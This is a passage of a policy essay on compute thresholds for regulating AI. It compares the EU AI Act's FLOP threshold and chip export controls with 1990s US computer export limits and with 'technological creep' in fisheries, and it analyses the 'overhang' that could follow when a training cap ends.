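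The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Ansari notes that this threshold is static while the compute used in frontier runs doubles about every six months, and reports a recommendation to raise it to 10^26. A regulator who wants to examine only the strongest models should raise the threshold as budgets grow and the frontier advances, but one who wants to prevent a particular capability has to lower it as better algorithms reduce the compute required. Heim and Koessler would avoid this choice by using compute only as a first filter and basing developers' obligations on tests of the model itself. That works for reporting rules, but not for a government that wants to prevent the model from being built, because the tests happen after training.

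Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) makes a case for loosening export controls. It says strict controls make sense if a short delay could let American companies reach superintelligence first and gain a permanent advantage. But it judged in February that scaling had "hit a wall" and that leading models had become commodities. On that view, the controls deprive Nvidia of its largest foreign market and help Chinese chipmakers while achieving very little.

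The commentary's premise that AI progress had plateaued was wrong. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) finds that the odds of a leading model solving a task in SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software bugs, grew about 5.8-fold a year. At that rate, a model that solves half the tasks would solve about 85% a year later. Some observers may have seen a plateau because models were already close to full marks on older tests of general knowledge. Chinese models also trailed American ones by more in November than in July, so the two were not interchangeable. By the commentary's own reasoning, these facts favour keeping or tightening the controls. Its concern about lost sales does not depend on a plateau.

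### Computer exports, 1996 to 2002

The United States previously set a fixed performance limit on computer exports and repeatedly raised it. It measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required licences to send machines above the limit to countries such as China and Russia. *Export Controls* (Johnson, 2000), Senate testimony from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, describes the thresholds up to early 2000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) and *Export Controls* (2002) give the later ones.

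| Date | Licence threshold for civilian buyers in China and Russia |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS |
| Before February 2000 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| Before January 2002 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The threshold rose 27-fold in six years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Officials argued that computers at the old levels had become too common to control, not that they had become harmless. Johnson noted that the government, in its own report, had found militarily significant uses for computers in the newly freed range, including aircraft design and radar, and had said it would have controlled them if they had been scarcer. One study had identified a 21,000 MTOPS machine used to design submarines. About three months after that figure appeared in the testimony, buyers in China could get such a machine without a licence.

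Ordinary hardware had passed the limit because individual machines became faster and engineers learned to link many cheap ones. GAO found that people had built clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the threshold of August 2000, from parts that needed no licence. GAO called the controls "ineffective" because they covered single machines, while buyers could combine as many as they liked. Keeping the threshold low would not have solved this. Officials at the Los Alamos laboratory said, however, that clusters were harder to operate than to build, because users had to do by hand much of what a supplier's software would otherwise do.

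This history supports the prediction that hardware outgrows a threshold, but it does not show that each increase in the threshold was unavoidable. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the study behind the 1996 change lacked evidence that the computers were uncontrollable. Because American companies dominated the market, much of the foreign supply that officials cited came from the exporters they regulated. Johnson also objected that the government relied on manufacturers' forecasts of their next products instead of actual sales. After the 1996 change, exporters sent several unlicensed machines to China and Russia, and GAO (1998) reported that 17 went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In 2002 GAO again found the increase poorly justified, according to IT World Canada's *GAO*, though officials had offered evidence that powerful systems would soon be widely available.

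Today's AI chip rules restrict processors, stacked memory and the machines that make both, while the 1990s rules left most components unrestricted. AI clusters also need fast links between chips, so replacing a few good chips with many weak ones costs more than it did for some scientific work in the 1990s. But the rules still exempt weaker chips in any quantity, and Chinese companies have ordered millions of workstation cards to try to combine them into clusters, as builders did in the 1990s.

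### Fishing boats that outgrew their limits

Fisheries offer a longer record of limiting inputs. Regulators often restrict the number of boats, their size or their days at sea, and skippers respond by improving whatever the rules don't restrict. Researchers call the resulting growth in catching power "technological creep". *Technological development in fisheries management*, a review of gear, engines and electronics, estimates that it averages 3.2% a year and reports that managers often ignore it. SeafoodSource reports that Deng Palomares and Daniel Pauly examined more than 50 studies and found a lower average of 2%. Even at that rate, ten boats would have the catching power of twenty after about 35 years.

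To offset efficiency gains, a government would have to tighten limits on training compute much faster than a regulator tightens limits on fishing. If fishing efficiency grows by 3.2% a year, the regulator has to cut the fleet by 27% over ten years to hold real fishing effort steady. At that rate, fishing efficiency would take about 35 years to triple, and algorithmic efficiency triples far sooner.

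Limits often become less effective over time because they count the wrong input. *Impact of technological creep on fishing effort and fishing mortality*, based on interviews with French, Danish and Basque crews, identifies changes such as twin trawls and longer nets that ordinary measures of fishing effort miss. Nvidia responded to export limits in a similar way, first slowing the links between its chips but keeping their computing speed, and later cutting the computing speed but keeping the memory. Regulators can add the missing features to the measure, but each one gives designers another limit to work around.

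Palomares and Pauly also found that better gear can hide the damage to fish populations. According to UBC, their university, boats go deeper and farther out, and new technology lets the industry make up for shrinking populations. Catches may therefore hold steady while a stock is failing. An AI regulator could make a similar mistake by watching the size of training runs, which a cap would hold constant while models kept improving.

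Fisheries managers can also limit the catch itself. The equivalent for AI would be a limit on what a model can do, enforced by testing. Better algorithms would not weaken this limit, but testing a model for every dangerous ability is far less reliable than weighing fish on the dock, and a regulator could not test a model until someone had trained it.

### What happens when a limit ends

Lifting a cap might let developers quickly train much stronger models, making up several years of delayed progress at once. This possibility is called an overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions for it. The cap must end suddenly or developers must find a way around it, and they must be able to catch up to where they would otherwise have been. If progress instead resumes at its old rate, a three-year pause delays everything by about three years.

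The size of the possible jump when a cap ends depends on what kept growing while it was in force. Suppose a cap holds training runs at 10^26 FLOP for three years, while the world's computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold a year. When the cap ends, developers with the same share of the world's chips could do a run about 16 times larger. They would already have used the algorithmic gains in their capped runs. If regulators had instead lowered the cap every year to hold capability constant, those gains would also have gone unused, and the possible jump in effective compute would be about 420-fold. A cap that limits capability more effectively therefore allows a larger jump when it ends, unless governments also restrict research and data centre construction.

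A capped developer is unlikely to catch up fully later, because developers learn from each run. AI Impacts argues that a laboratory would do better at a 10^28 FLOP run if it had done a 10^27 FLOP run the year before. Stronger models also bring revenue, investment, recruits and data, and a capped developer gets less of each. A company that pauses briefly on its own misses much less of this experience. The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, which implies almost complete catch-up.

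Training compute should grow more slowly after an export control on chips ends than after a training cap ends. A developer under a cap may already have chips that are idle or doing other work, while a country under chip controls has to order, receive and install them. Chip factories also take time to expand. The buyer's own government may cause further delay, as Beijing did with the H200 chips that Washington had licensed.

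A government can reduce the shock of lifting a compute cap by raising the cap in steps, or by replacing it with a rule that allows larger training runs after safety tests. Either policy gives regulators time to examine each new generation of models. AI Impacts prefers such arrangements to a cap that simply expires. The steps have to account for better algorithms as well as hardware. If algorithmic efficiency triples between two steps and the cap doubles, developers get six times as much effective compute.
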